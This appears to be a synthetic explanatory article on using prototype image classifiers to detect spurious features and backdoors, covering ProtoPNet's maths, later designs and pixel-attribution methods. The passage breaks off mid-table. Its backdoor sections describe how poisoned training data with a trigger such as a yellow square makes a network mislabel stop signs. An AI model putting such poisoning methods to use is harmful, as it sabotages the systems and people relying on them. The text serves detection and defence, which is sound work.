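# Prototype networks as a way to find backdoors and spurious features in image classifiers

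## Spurious features, backdoors and why test accuracy misses them

A prototype network is an image classifier that labels a new picture by comparing parts of it with stored examples. For instance, it labels a bird a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the pictures the network learned from. A person can look at the stored examples and judge whether they are sensible. Researchers have therefore proposed using prototype networks to catch spurious features and backdoors, two faults that ordinary testing tends to miss. A spurious feature is an accidental cue, such as a watermark or a patch of grass. A backdoor is a hidden response that somebody plants on purpose.

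### Classifiers, training sets and test sets

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The program receives the picture as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps called layers. Each layer turns one set of numbers into another. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, write the chain as two functions, h and g. The first, h, turns an image x into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the picture. The second, g, turns that vector into a probability for each class. The classifier is f(x) = g(h(x)), and its answer is the class with the highest probability.

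Training determines what the numbers in a feature vector stand for; nobody decides this in advance. Engineers collect a training set, a large number of labeled pictures, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the network's internal settings to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the labels. To check the result, the engineers hold back some of the pictures as a test set. Test accuracy is the share of these that the network labels correctly.

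Engineers usually split a dataset at random, so the test images resemble the training images even in ways nobody thought about. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* to show what this hides. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when position no longer gave away the answer, because it had learned the locations of the shapes instead of the shapes themselves. A rule based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) could have solved the original test, so the test score could not show which rule the network had learned.

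### Spurious features

A spurious feature occurs with a class in the training data but is not part of what defines the class. Location was one in the toy case. Grass is another if most of the cows in a collection stand on it. Geirhos and colleagues cite a classifier that failed on cows outside their usual grassland. They also cite a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from the hospitals in its data but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals.

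Such features get into the data in two ways, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). Some correlations exist in the world, such as water birds spending more time on water than land birds do. Others come from data collection, as when every picture of a water bird carries the same photographer's signature. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on either kind. What counts as spurious depends on the task, since a model that classifies habitats should rely on the water rather than the bird.

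Surveys disagree about what counts as spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) calls an attribute spurious when it is "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts* rejects such definitions because a spurious correlation can be perfect. That seems right here, since a watermark on every horse picture predicts "horse" without error and is the sort of cue an inspector wants to find.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains why ordinary classifiers learn to rely on the grass even when the cow is also in the picture. If nine in ten cows stand on grass, a network that detects grass already classifies those nine correctly and confidently. The loss on them flattens out, leaving little pressure to learn what a cow looks like, and the network then overfits to the few cows elsewhere. The main remedy is to rebalance the data until the correlation disappears, but that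 often requires finding the correlation first.

The problem persists in larger and more accurate networks. *UNBOX* (2026), which presents a method for describing in words what a closed classifier responds to, reports that for the class "baseball player" the general scenery of outdoor sport outweighed anything specific to baseball. Vision transformers, a newer family of networks, relied on the scene even more. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) compared two networks that both reached strong accuracy on a task involving glasses, and found that they relied on quite different spurious patterns, which the accuracy figures did not show.

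### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model so that a chosen input pattern, called the trigger, produces a chosen wrong answer. Attackers usually plant one by poisoning the training data, which means altering some of the examples and often their labels. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates backdoors from cruder poisoning that makes a model worse at everything. The cruder kind usually shows up in standard performance figures, whereas a backdoored model works normally until the trigger appears.

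The table below gives invented figures for three networks that tell horses from cows. The test set has 500 photographs of each animal. For the network with the spurious feature, 90% of the horse photographs and none of the cow photographs carry a watermark, in both the training and test data. For the backdoored network, an attacker has poisoned the training data so that the network learns to classify images with a small yellow square as horses.

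| Network | Ordinary test images | Horses without the pattern | Cows with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Spurious feature (watermark) | 97% | 60% | 10% |
| Backdoor (yellow square) | 97% | 97% | 3% |

The watermark network correctly classifies all 450 watermarked horses, 30 of the 50 unmarked ones and 490 of the 500 cows, for a total of 970 out of 1,000. Only the 50 unmarked horses expose its weakness. The backdoored network also scores 97%, but its fault doesn't show because no test picture contains the yellow square. The last two columns would reveal both faults, but the engineer must already suspect the watermark or the square to fill them in.

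In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to recognise US traffic signs on poisoned data in which stop signs with a yellow square were labelled as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell more than the average, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a buyer who has paid someone else to train the network may have no clean version to compare it with.

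Truong and colleagues tested this more widely in 2020, using three network designs, two image datasets and four kinds of trigger. The attacks' success rates varied a lot, and several combinations of network and trigger worked more than 60% of the time. The choice of trigger had very little effect on ordinary accuracy. Accuracy on held-out images from the poisoned dataset was also close to accuracy on clean images, so comparing the two did little to reveal a backdoor. According to NIST, backdoor attacks have since become harder to detect.

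### What separates the two faults

A spurious feature arises by accident, and the images containing it are labeled correctly, as when a photo of a horse with a watermark is labeled "horse". In the usual poisoning attack, someone adds a trigger to an image and changes its label, so that a stop sign is labeled "speed limit". Poisoned images should therefore be easier to find by inspection, because the wrong label is visible at a glance. The watermarked horse looks fine until the inspector checks which part of the image the network is using.

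Spurious features and backdoors also differ in how many pictures contain them. A spurious feature may appear in most pictures of a class. In Truong and colleagues' typical set-up, the poisoned pictures made up a tenth of one class and around 2% of all the flower photographs, so someone browsing the data could easily miss them.

Backdoors can be hard to distinguish from spurious features. In what NIST calls clean-label attacks, the attacker leaves the labels alone, so there is no mislabelled stop sign to notice. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that nobody can tell triggers from natural features without making assumptions about the data. *Navigating Shortcuts* treats a trigger as another input feature spuriously correlated with the target class, which makes a backdoor a deliberate shortcut. A method that exposes shortcuts might therefore expose backdoors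 too.

### The proposal

A prototype is a stored feature vector, usually tied to a patch of a training image, and a prototype network computes its class scores from similarities to its prototypes. If the network relies on a watermark, the watermark should therefore affect the scores through those similarities. In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) argued, before testing the idea, that a learned artifact must show up in at least one prototype of the affected class, and that one could then delete that prototype. In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) made the stronger claim that misleading cues influence the output only if the prototypes detect them. They added that a person can point out the offending prototypes so that further training steers the network away from them.

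The rival approach is post hoc explanation, which computes an explanation afterwards for a model that was not built to explain itself. A common form is a heatmap that marks the regions of the picture with the most influence on the answer. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, give an example of how this can fail. They planted a spurious feature, a red square in the corner of the training pictures of sheep, and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network then mistook many ordinary sheep for cows because they had no square. For one such sheep, a standard heatmap method called Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the animal. The heatmap could hardly have shown the cause of the error, because the square was missing from the picture.

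Prototypes come from training images, which is where the square appears, so a prototype network could in principle have shown it. Bacha and George didn't try one. They found the square with a post hoc method that traces a prediction back to regions of particular training images. Their example is therefore a good reason to look at training images, but a weaker reason to build the explanation into the model.

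The best-known case for building interpretability into a model is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), a commentary by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. She argues that a post hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere. If it did, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when.

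Agreement between two models is not enough either, because they can give the same answers for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simpler model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin says this doesn't follow, because age and criminal history correlate with race and COMPAS may have used only those.

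Rudin objects that heatmaps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. She prints two heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. She proposes using models whose explanation is the calculation itself, and her example for computer vision is an early prototype network. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. She also suspects that when many different models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them will be interpretable, though finding it may take real effort.

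Rudin writes that if every opaque model could be replaced by an equally accurate interpretable one, people would find faults in their models and data that they couldn't see before. This is the part of her argument most relevant to spurious features and backdoors, but it has the least support. Her example is a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on images from one type of machine. She says an interpretable model would have exposed this, but adds that "even an explainable model" would have done so. The example therefore supports looking inside the model, but doesn't show that prototypes work better than heatmaps. A faithful calculation can also still be hard to read, because a prototype is a list of numbers and people only see a picture of it.

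The proposal works in practice only if four conditions hold. First, a prototype must represent the fault. A watermark or trigger can change a similarity score even if the stored example behind that score doesn't contain it. Second, the picture that stands for the prototype must show accurately what the network responds to. If it highlights a whole corner of a horse photograph, the network could be responding to the grass or the watermark. Third, a person must recognise the fault as a fault, and Bontempelli and colleagues assume this person is "sufficiently expert and motivated". Fourth, somebody must be able to remove the fault and leave a classifier that still works. In their 2021 tests, Gautam and colleagues found traces of the artifacts in most of the prototypes, so there was no single bad one to delete.

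## How a prototype network classifies an image

Most later prototype networks modify ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *This Looks Like That* and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. Rudin, a co-author, gives it as her example of an interpretable vision model. It needs only one label per training picture, such as "clay-colored sparrow", so nobody has to mark where the head or the wing is.

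### From pixels to a class score

The network passes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels through convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture and preserve its layout. Chen and colleagues took most of these layers from standard networks already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and added two of their own. The output is a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. Each list is a latent patch, the feature vector for one region of the image. Each of the 49 latent patches corresponds only roughly to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, because the layers also use pixels outside the square.

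A prototype is a list of numbers of the same length. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each class, or 2,000 for the 200 birds, and each belongs to a single class. To compare a prototype p with a latent patch z, the network subtracts one list from the other, squares the differences and adds them up:

d² = (z₁ − p₁)² + (z₂ − p₂)² + …

It then converts this squared distance into a similarity:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

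The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the similarity finite for an exact match. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.21. A squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.40, a distance of 1 scores 0.69 and a distance of 4 scores 0.22. The similarity drops steeply at first and then levels off towards zero, so one prototype at 0.1 scores more than ten prototypes at 4 combined.

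The network compares each prototype with the image's 49 latent patches, and the resulting 49 similarity scores form the prototype's activation map. The network keeps only the highest score in each map. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 on a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 on a prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

Because the network takes the maximum, a prototype's score doesn't depend on where in the picture the match occurs, or how often. This is useful for recognizing a bird's head, which may be anywhere in the frame. But it also means that a sticker in one corner can produce a prototype's full score, even if the other 48 latent patches look nothing like the prototype.

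The last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class:

score of class k = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

Here m is the total number of prototypes, and each class has its own set of weights. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 100%. The sum has no constant term, so an image can affect a score only through its similarities to the prototypes. This supports Bontempelli and colleagues' claim that a misleading cue can affect the answer only through the prototypes.

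### A worked example

In this invented example, a network has two classes of bird and two prototypes for each. Class A has "beak" and "coloured square", the second because many of its training photographs contained such a square. Class B has "wing" and "tail". Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other, the values ProtoPNet uses at the start of training. The constant ε is 0.0001. The input image shows a class B bird with a coloured square beside it.

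| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak (A) | 4 | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.11 |
| Coloured square (A) | 0.1 | 2.40 | 2.40 | −1.20 |
| Wing (B) | 0.5 | 1.10 | −0.55 | 1.10 |
| Tail (B) | 1 | 0.69 | −0.35 | 0.69 |
| Total | | | 1.72 | 0.48 |

The network classifies the image as A, with a probability of about 78%. If the square is removed and the bird looks the same, the closest latent patch to the square prototype is at a distance of 4, and the similarity falls to 0.22. The scores become about −0.45 for A and 1.57 for B, and the network classifies the image as B, with a probability of about 88%.

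The calculation is the same whether the square got into the training photographs by accident or an attacker put it there, and an inspector could notice it in two ways. Local inspection of the wrong answer would show that the square contributed 2.40 of the 2.62 points from class A's own prototypes. Global inspection would reveal the square among class A's prototypes even if there were no photograph of a class B bird next to a square.

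The example is convenient because a single prototype represents the square and nothing else. Suppose instead that class A's second prototype came from a picture of a throat with no square in it. The convolutional layers mix information from neighbouring pixels, so a square in the new photograph could still shift a latent patch to within 0.1 of that prototype. Every number in the table would stay the same, but the inspector would see a throat instead of a square.

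### How training sets the prototypes

Training a ProtoPNet takes three stages, which engineers can repeat. In the first, an algorithm adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together while the last layer's weights stay at 1 and −0.5. It minimises the sum

cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers and measures how little probability the network gives to the correct labels. The other two terms are the cluster loss and the separation loss. For n training images they are:

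Clst = (1/n) · Σ (smallest d² between any latent patch of the image and any prototype of its own class)

Sep = −(1/n) · Σ (smallest d² between any latent patch of the image and any prototype of another class)

Lowering the cluster loss brings at least one patch of every training image close to a prototype of its class. The separation loss has a minus sign, so lowering it pushes an image's patches away from the prototypes of other classes. The weight of −0.5 has a similar effect, because resembling another class's prototype lowers the image's score for its own class.

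Chen and colleagues wanted these terms to produce prototypes that are characteristic of one class and absent from the others. A watermark that appears on every horse picture and on no cow picture fits that description. The three terms don't distinguish a part of the animal from a mark on the photograph. In the worked example, the square prototype remains because the training set has no pictures of class B birds beside coloured squares. Many such pictures would have raised both the cross-entropy and the separation loss for that prototype.

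The second stage is projection. Up to this point a prototype is a list of numbers that the algorithm has tuned freely, and it need not match anything in a real image. Projection replaces it with the nearest latent patch from any training image of the same class:

p ← the latent patch z, among all training images labelled with p's class, that minimises ‖z − p‖

After projection, the prototype is exactly the feature vector of one region in a specific photograph, which an inspector can open. Projection uses the photographs' labels even when they are wrong, so a stop sign that an attacker has labelled "speed limit" can supply a speed-limit prototype.

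Projection moves the prototypes, which could damage the classifier. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning class is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per class, however, their formula requires a lead of about 14 to 16 points, and the proof assumes that the weights for other classes are zero. For closer decisions, engineers have to measure the effect. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues report in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) that ProtoPFormer, a network from 2022, omits projection because its accuracy fell afterward. They think the prototypes were probably too far from any latent patch to begin with.

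Leaving out projection matters to an inspector because the training patch nearest to an unprojected prototype may be arbitrarily far from it. A designer can still display that patch, but if it is far away, an inspector learns little from it about what the network compares images with. Projection makes the match exact, so the inspector doesn't have to check the distance. Without projection, the distance may still be small in practice. *ProtoSolo* (2025), which presents a network that decides from a single activated prototype, reports that prototypes trained without projection still matched image features closely.

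The third stage refits only the last layer and keeps the convolutional layers and prototypes fixed. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and the classes it doesn't belong to from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted to reduce reasoning by elimination, in which the network assigns a bird to one species because it doesn't look like another. If those weights reached zero in the worked example, the bird beside the square would score 2.62 for A and 1.79 for B. The network would still misclassify it, but the explanation would be shorter because only a class's own prototypes would affect its score.

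Some of the resulting prototypes show background. To prune them, Chen and colleagues automatically remove prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes, as patches of sky or foliage often do. This filter would miss spurious features that appear in only one class, which are the ones that matter most here. If a watermark appears only on horse pictures, for example, the patches nearest to its prototype all come from horse pictures, so the filter would keep it just as it would keep a prototype of a mane.

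In 2019 tests on six base networks, ProtoPNet classified between 76.1% and 80.2% of the bird photographs correctly. It did better than the ordinary version of the same network in two cases and worse in four, by at most 3.5 percentage points. These photographs were cropped to the bird, which removes much of the background and any spurious features in it. On uncropped photographs, three of the networks scored between 72.7% and 75.7%, about four to six points lower.

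### PIP-Net's scoring sheet

In *PIP-Net* (2023), Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues criticized the cluster loss for assuming that images of the same class share the same parts. In their example, cartoon children are happy when the picture contains a sun or a dog. A network trained to bring all "happy" pictures close to the same prototypes may learn one prototype that matches both suns and dogs. People wouldn't call the two similar, and no single picture could represent that prototype.

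PIP-Net (Patch-based Intuitive Prototypes Network) learns its prototypes before it uses the class labels. Its convolutional layers produce a grid of 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 cells, which is finer than ProtoPNet's. Each cell holds a latent patch, and each number in the patch stands for one prototype, so PIP-Net has no stored vectors to compare patches with. Softmax scales the numbers in each cell to sum to 1, so each can be read as the probability that the patch belongs to a given prototype. A prototype's presence score is its highest value across the grid, between 0 and 1. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) calls these prototypes indirect, in contrast to ProtoPNet's explicit vectors. The word "prototype" is used a little loosely here, because PIP-Net stores a detector for a kind of patch, which is illustrated by the training patches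 that activate it.

The first phase of training is self-supervised, meaning that the target comes from the images themselves. The algorithm makes two altered versions of a picture, for instance with different colours, that a person would still consider alike. An alignment loss then encourages the network to assign the same prototype to the same patch in both versions:

L_A = −(average over the grid of log(z′ · z″))

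The expression z′ · z″ multiplies the two lists of probabilities entry by entry and adds the products. If both versions assign a patch to prototype 5 with certainty, the sum is 1 and the loss is 0. If both split the patch evenly between prototypes 5 and 6, the sum is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, even though the versions agree. The loss therefore favours assigning each patch to exactly one prototype.

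A network could bring this loss down to zero by assigning every patch of every picture to the same prototype. A second term prevents that:

L_T = −(average over prototypes of log(tanh(sum of the prototype's presence scores in the batch) + ε))

A batch is the small group of images that the algorithm processes at once. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a prototype has to occur somewhere in the batch, but occurring more often makes almost no difference. This avoids penalising either common prototypes, such as sky, or rare ones, such as an unusual marking.

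In the second phase, the algorithm adds the class labels and trains the last layer along with the rest of the network. The last layer's weights are all zero or positive, and training favours zeros. Nauta and colleagues call the result a scoring sheet. The score for a class is the sum of its prototypes' presence scores, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "coloured square" has a weight of 3 for class A and "wing" has a weight of 2 for class B. A class B bird beside a square, with presence scores of 1.0 for the square and 0.9 for the wing, gets 3.0 points for A and 1.8 for B. Because no weight is negative, the wing cannot take points away from A. Without the square, A gets 0 and B still gets 1.8.

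PIP-Net appeals to an inspector mainly because it uses few prototypes. On the 200 bird species in 2023, its more accurate version used 495 prototypes, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000, and classified 84.3% of the test photographs correctly. A typical prediction involved about ten prototypes across all classes and four for the predicted class. More than 99% of the weights in the last layer were zero. PIP-Net can't count, because a presence score is the same for one wheel as for four.

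Nauta and colleagues also claim that PIP-Net can abstain on unfamiliar images. An ordinary classifier's softmax probabilities must sum to 100% even when an image belongs to none of its classes, so it always appears to have an answer. PIP-Net omits softmax after training, and an image with none of the relevant prototypes scores close to zero for every class. In a 2023 test, they set a threshold for each class that accepted 95% of ordinary test images. The network trained on cats and dogs then accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs as pets, which were the lowest and highest error rates across all six pairings of datasets.

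That is good evidence that PIP-Net recognises whole images of the wrong kind, but little evidence about how it handles images that carry a spurious feature or a trigger. In the invented example, a teapot beside a coloured square would score 3.0 for class A, because the square alone is enough. The scoring sheet abstains when there is no evidence for a class, but a spurious feature or trigger provides false evidence.

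### What later designs change for an inspector

*Beyond L₂* (2026), which extends a method of formal explanation to several kinds of prototype network, still describes the same basic method, in which the network takes the maximum similarity for each prototype and then a weighted sum of these maxima for each class. Designs differ in how many prototypes there are to inspect, whether classes share them, and whether each one is a real training patch.

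Giving each class a fixed number of prototypes produces duplicates. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 53 papers in *This looks like what?*, attribute this to parts that distinguish groups of classes rather than single ones. For example, a red head may separate a dozen bird species from the rest, and ProtoPNet would need a separate red-head prototype for each of them. ProtoPool, from 2022, lets classes share a pool of prototypes and uses 202 for the 200 bird species. Sharing leaves fewer pictures to check, but the inspector also needs the weights, because a picture no longer belongs to a single class. Elhadri and colleagues found no method for choosing the best number of prototypes. A small set is easier to read, while a larger one lets the network learn prototypes with clearer meanings.

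Duplicate prototypes also arise within a class. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, attribute them to the features of a class shrinking towards a single average late in training, which draws the class's prototypes together. All ten prototypes of a species may then show the same patch of plumage. Their network forces the prototypes of a class to be orthogonal, or at right angles to one another in feature space, so they cannot coincide. It also adjusts how many prototypes each class keeps. An inspector should see fewer repeats and more of the parts that the network uses.

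Ma and colleagues' ProtoViT, from 2024, changes the shape of a prototype. It replaces the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into small squares and computes a feature vector for each. Each prototype is made of up to four of these vectors, which must match neighbouring squares but can match them in different arrangements. The inspector sees a few small boxes that follow the shape of the part, instead of one rectangle that might contain a beak, an eye and some sky. There are still ten prototypes per class, and projection still ties each one to real training patches. ProtoViT classified 85.4% of the birds correctly, compared with 84.3% for the ordinary transformer it was built on. However, a transformer blends information from across the picture, so a box may not contain everything that affected its feature vector.

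Prototypes can also cover regions that don't touch. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) treats each prototype as a set of feature vectors with no fixed arrangement, which suits shapes such as a curved horn. All classes share one bank of prototypes, with no set number reserved for each class.

Other designs from 2026 no longer tie each prototype to a particular training patch. ProtoQuant, by Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), leaves an existing image network unchanged and learns a codebook, a list of typical feature vectors that all classes share. Training moves each code towards the latent patches nearest to it, without using labels. No step in training replaces a code with a real latent patch, although Janusz and colleagues describe the codes as grounded in the training data. The inspector sees each code's nearest training patches, which may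 come from several classes.

ProtoQuant also shows that a short explanation can leave out a lot. On the bird photographs, it reached 87.76% accuracy with the full codebook. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten prototypes with the highest weights for each class, accuracy fell to 67.21%. The full model's decisions had depended on many more prototypes than anyone would look through, and a fault could have been among them. Further training raised the smaller model's accuracy to 86.07%, but it is a different model and needs its own inspection.

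OPAL, by Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), relies least on stored examples. It gives each class five prototypes, which are fixed directions chosen before training, and the network learns to produce features that line up with them. It has no projection step, and classes don't share prototypes. The evidence for a prediction is the region of the new image that each prototype selected. Carretero and colleagues also display regions from other images of the same class for comparison. This makes local inspection straightforward, but global inspection requires collecting examples for every prototype first. OPAL classified 85.6% of the birds correctly, against 84.2% for the ordinary network it was built on, so its built-in explanation didn't reduce accuracy on that task.

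| Network | Prototypes for 200 bird species | Shared between classes | Each one a real training patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | No | Yes |
| PIP-Net | 495 | Yes | No |
| ProtoViT | 2,000, each of up to four pieces | No | Yes |
| ProtoQuant | About 2,000 by its rule of thumb | Yes | No, but trained to lie close to them |
| OPAL | 1,000 | No | No |

Many systems that researchers call prototype-based offer even less to inspect. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 medical imaging papers in detail, chosen to cover the range of methods, and found that only 26 gave explicit explanations based on parts or cases. Many of the others used prototypes for purposes such as learning from few labelled scans or adapting a model to a new hospital. Only four of the 26 tested whether their explanations were faithful to the model.

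## Turning a prototype into a picture

Projection ties each ProtoPNet prototype to one cell of a training photograph, but a program then chooses which pixels to show an inspector. That program doesn't affect the class scores, so the picture is a post hoc explanation and can be wrong even when the similarity score is the one the network used.

### Enlarging the activation map

To draw a prototype, ProtoPNet computes the prototype's activation map for the photograph it came from. It stretches the 7 by 7 map to the photograph's 224 by 224 pixels, so that each cell covers 32 by 32, and draws a box around the highest values. The same procedure marks the matching region in a new image. Gautam and colleagues describe the stretching as bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values according to their distance. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues,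 2023) describes a smoother bicubic version and gives the box as the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of values.

Suppose the bottom-left cell of the grid has a similarity of 2.40 and the cell to its right has 0.40. Bilinear interpolation places these values at the centres of the two cells and assigns 1.40 to the point halfway between them, although the network never computed a similarity for that point. The enlarged map has 50,176 values, all derived from 49 measurements. If a line of text and some grass lie in the same cell, the map cannot separate them. Carmichael and colleagues warn that the smooth result leads non-experts to read it as an estimate of every pixel's importance.

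A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it, and this is much larger than the cell's own square. A typical convolutional filter combines a cell with its eight neighbours, so one such layer on the 7 by 7 grid makes a cell depend on 3 by 3 cells, or 96 pixels a side. Two layers extend this to 160 pixels and three to 224, so with three layers the central cell depends on the whole photograph. Carmichael and colleagues report that the average receptive field covers 100% of the image in most of the networks used in earlier papers. The lowest average was about 70%, for the VGG19 network.

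Stretching the map also assumes that each part of the grid describes the same part of the photograph. The class scores don't depend on this. Swapping the grid's rows and columns would leave every prototype's maximum similarity and every class score unchanged, but it would move the box. In ordinary convolutional networks the positions do roughly correspond, which is why the boxes often look sensible.

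### Passing relevance back to the pixels

In 2021, Gautam and colleagues proposed prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which replaces the stretching with a calculation that runs backward through the network's layers. They adapted it from layer-wise relevance propagation, a post hoc method for ordinary classifiers. PRP starts with a prototype's similarity score, s, and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. The amount a unit or pixel receives is its relevance.

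The whole score first goes to the cell with the highest similarity, and the other 48 cells get nothing. PRP then divides it among the D numbers in that cell's latent patch, according to how closely each one matches the corresponding number in the prototype:

R_c = s · γ_c / (γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_D), where γ_c = 1 / ((z_c − p_c)² + ε)

The coloured square from the earlier example has a squared distance of 0.1 and a similarity of 2.40. If its latent patch had only three numbers, and their squared differences from the prototype were 0.01, 0.04 and 0.05, the values of γ would be about 100, 25 and 20. The three numbers would receive 1.66, 0.41 and 0.33 of the similarity, which add up to 2.40.

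In the convolutional layers, each unit j passes its relevance to the units that feed it. The contribution of unit i is its value times the connecting weight, z_ij = x_i · w_ij, and only positive contributions count:

R_i←j = R_j · z⁺_ij / (sum of all positive contributions to j)

If three units contribute 3, 1 and −2, they receive three quarters, one quarter and none of the relevance. A unit that feeds several others adds up what it receives from each of them. For the last step, from the first layer to the pixels, the rule is

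R_i←j = R_j · (z_ij − l_i·w⁺_ij − h_i·w⁻_ij) / (sum of the same expression over all inputs to j)

Here l and h are the lowest and highest possible pixel values, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. The expression in brackets is the pixel's contribution minus the smallest contribution it could make.

Apart from the small constant ε, the shares add up to 1 at every step, so the total relevance of the pixels equals the similarity score. But relevance can still go to the wrong pixels. For example, when PRP divides relevance among the D numbers, a number near zero in both the patch and the prototype counts as a close match, so a feature absent from both gets as much relevance as one present in both. The map also doesn't show which pixels weakened the match, because PRP ignores negative contributions in the convolutional layers.

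PRP can mark separate areas that belong to a single cell. In one 2021 example, the map for a stop-sign prototype marked both a yellow square and the letters "ST". In the 2023 journal version, Gautam and colleagues report that interpolation took 0.001 seconds per image and that PRP added 0.71 seconds. At that speed, PRP would take about 24 minutes to draw all 2,000 prototypes of the bird network.

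### The horse and the watermark

PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of photographs, is a natural test case because between 15% and 20% of its horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark. Gautam and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on the collection in 2021. One of the network's ten horse prototypes came from a photograph of a horse on grass, with the watermark in the lower left corner. The enlarged activation map highlighted that corner, which contains both grass and text, while the PRP map put high relevance on parts of the text. For a new photograph, the enlarged map spread across the whole picture, but the PRP map again highlighted the watermark.

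The 2021 PRP maps showed what the four prototypes that responded most strongly to one test image were responding to: one to the horse, one to a rider, one to grass and one to the watermark. In the enlarged map, the watermark prototype seemed to cover a large area of background.

An inspector with only the enlarged map might blame the grass and collect photographs of horses on sand, which would leave the watermark in place. But the horse example relies on people interpreting maps, and a map that highlights a watermark is convincing partly because the viewer already suspects the watermark. A stronger test is to change the highlighted pixels and measure how the similarity to the prototype changes.

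### Do the highlighted pixels produce the match?

Gautam and colleagues ran such a test in 2021 on a network trained to recognize traffic signs. Half of its stop-sign training pictures had a yellow square on them. The test started from an image of random noise and added back the pixels of a real photograph, in the order of importance given by each map. With a good map, the image's similarity to the prototype should recover after a few pixels. Averaged over 50 stop signs and all ten prototypes, similarity rose much faster with PRP than with enlarged maps, whether or not the signs had the square. The test also showed that two prototypes had high similarity even to random noise.

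Carmichael and colleagues repeated the test in 2023, but could include PRP for only two networks because its code supported only the ResNet family. On a shortened ResNet18, PRP needed 25.4% of the pixels to recover the original similarity, compared with 96.8% for the enlarged map. On a shortened ResNet50, PRP needed all the pixels, and the enlarged map needed 97.8%. PRP's advantage therefore depends on the network, so an inspector would benefit from running the test on the model being inspected.

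In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) covered the pixels that each method ranked highest, 0.1% of the image at a time up to 2%, and measured how much of the similarity to the prototype remained. They tested enlarged maps, PRP and SmoothGrad, which estimates how sensitive the similarity is to each pixel and averages the result over noisy copies of the image. They applied these methods to ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree replaces ProtoPNet's weighted sum with a decision tree and compares the image with one prototype at each branching point.

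The table gives the average share of a prototype's similarity that remained in these 2023 tests. A lower figure means the method found pixels that mattered more.

| Network and photographs | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (VGG19), cropped birds | 41% | 37% | 39% |
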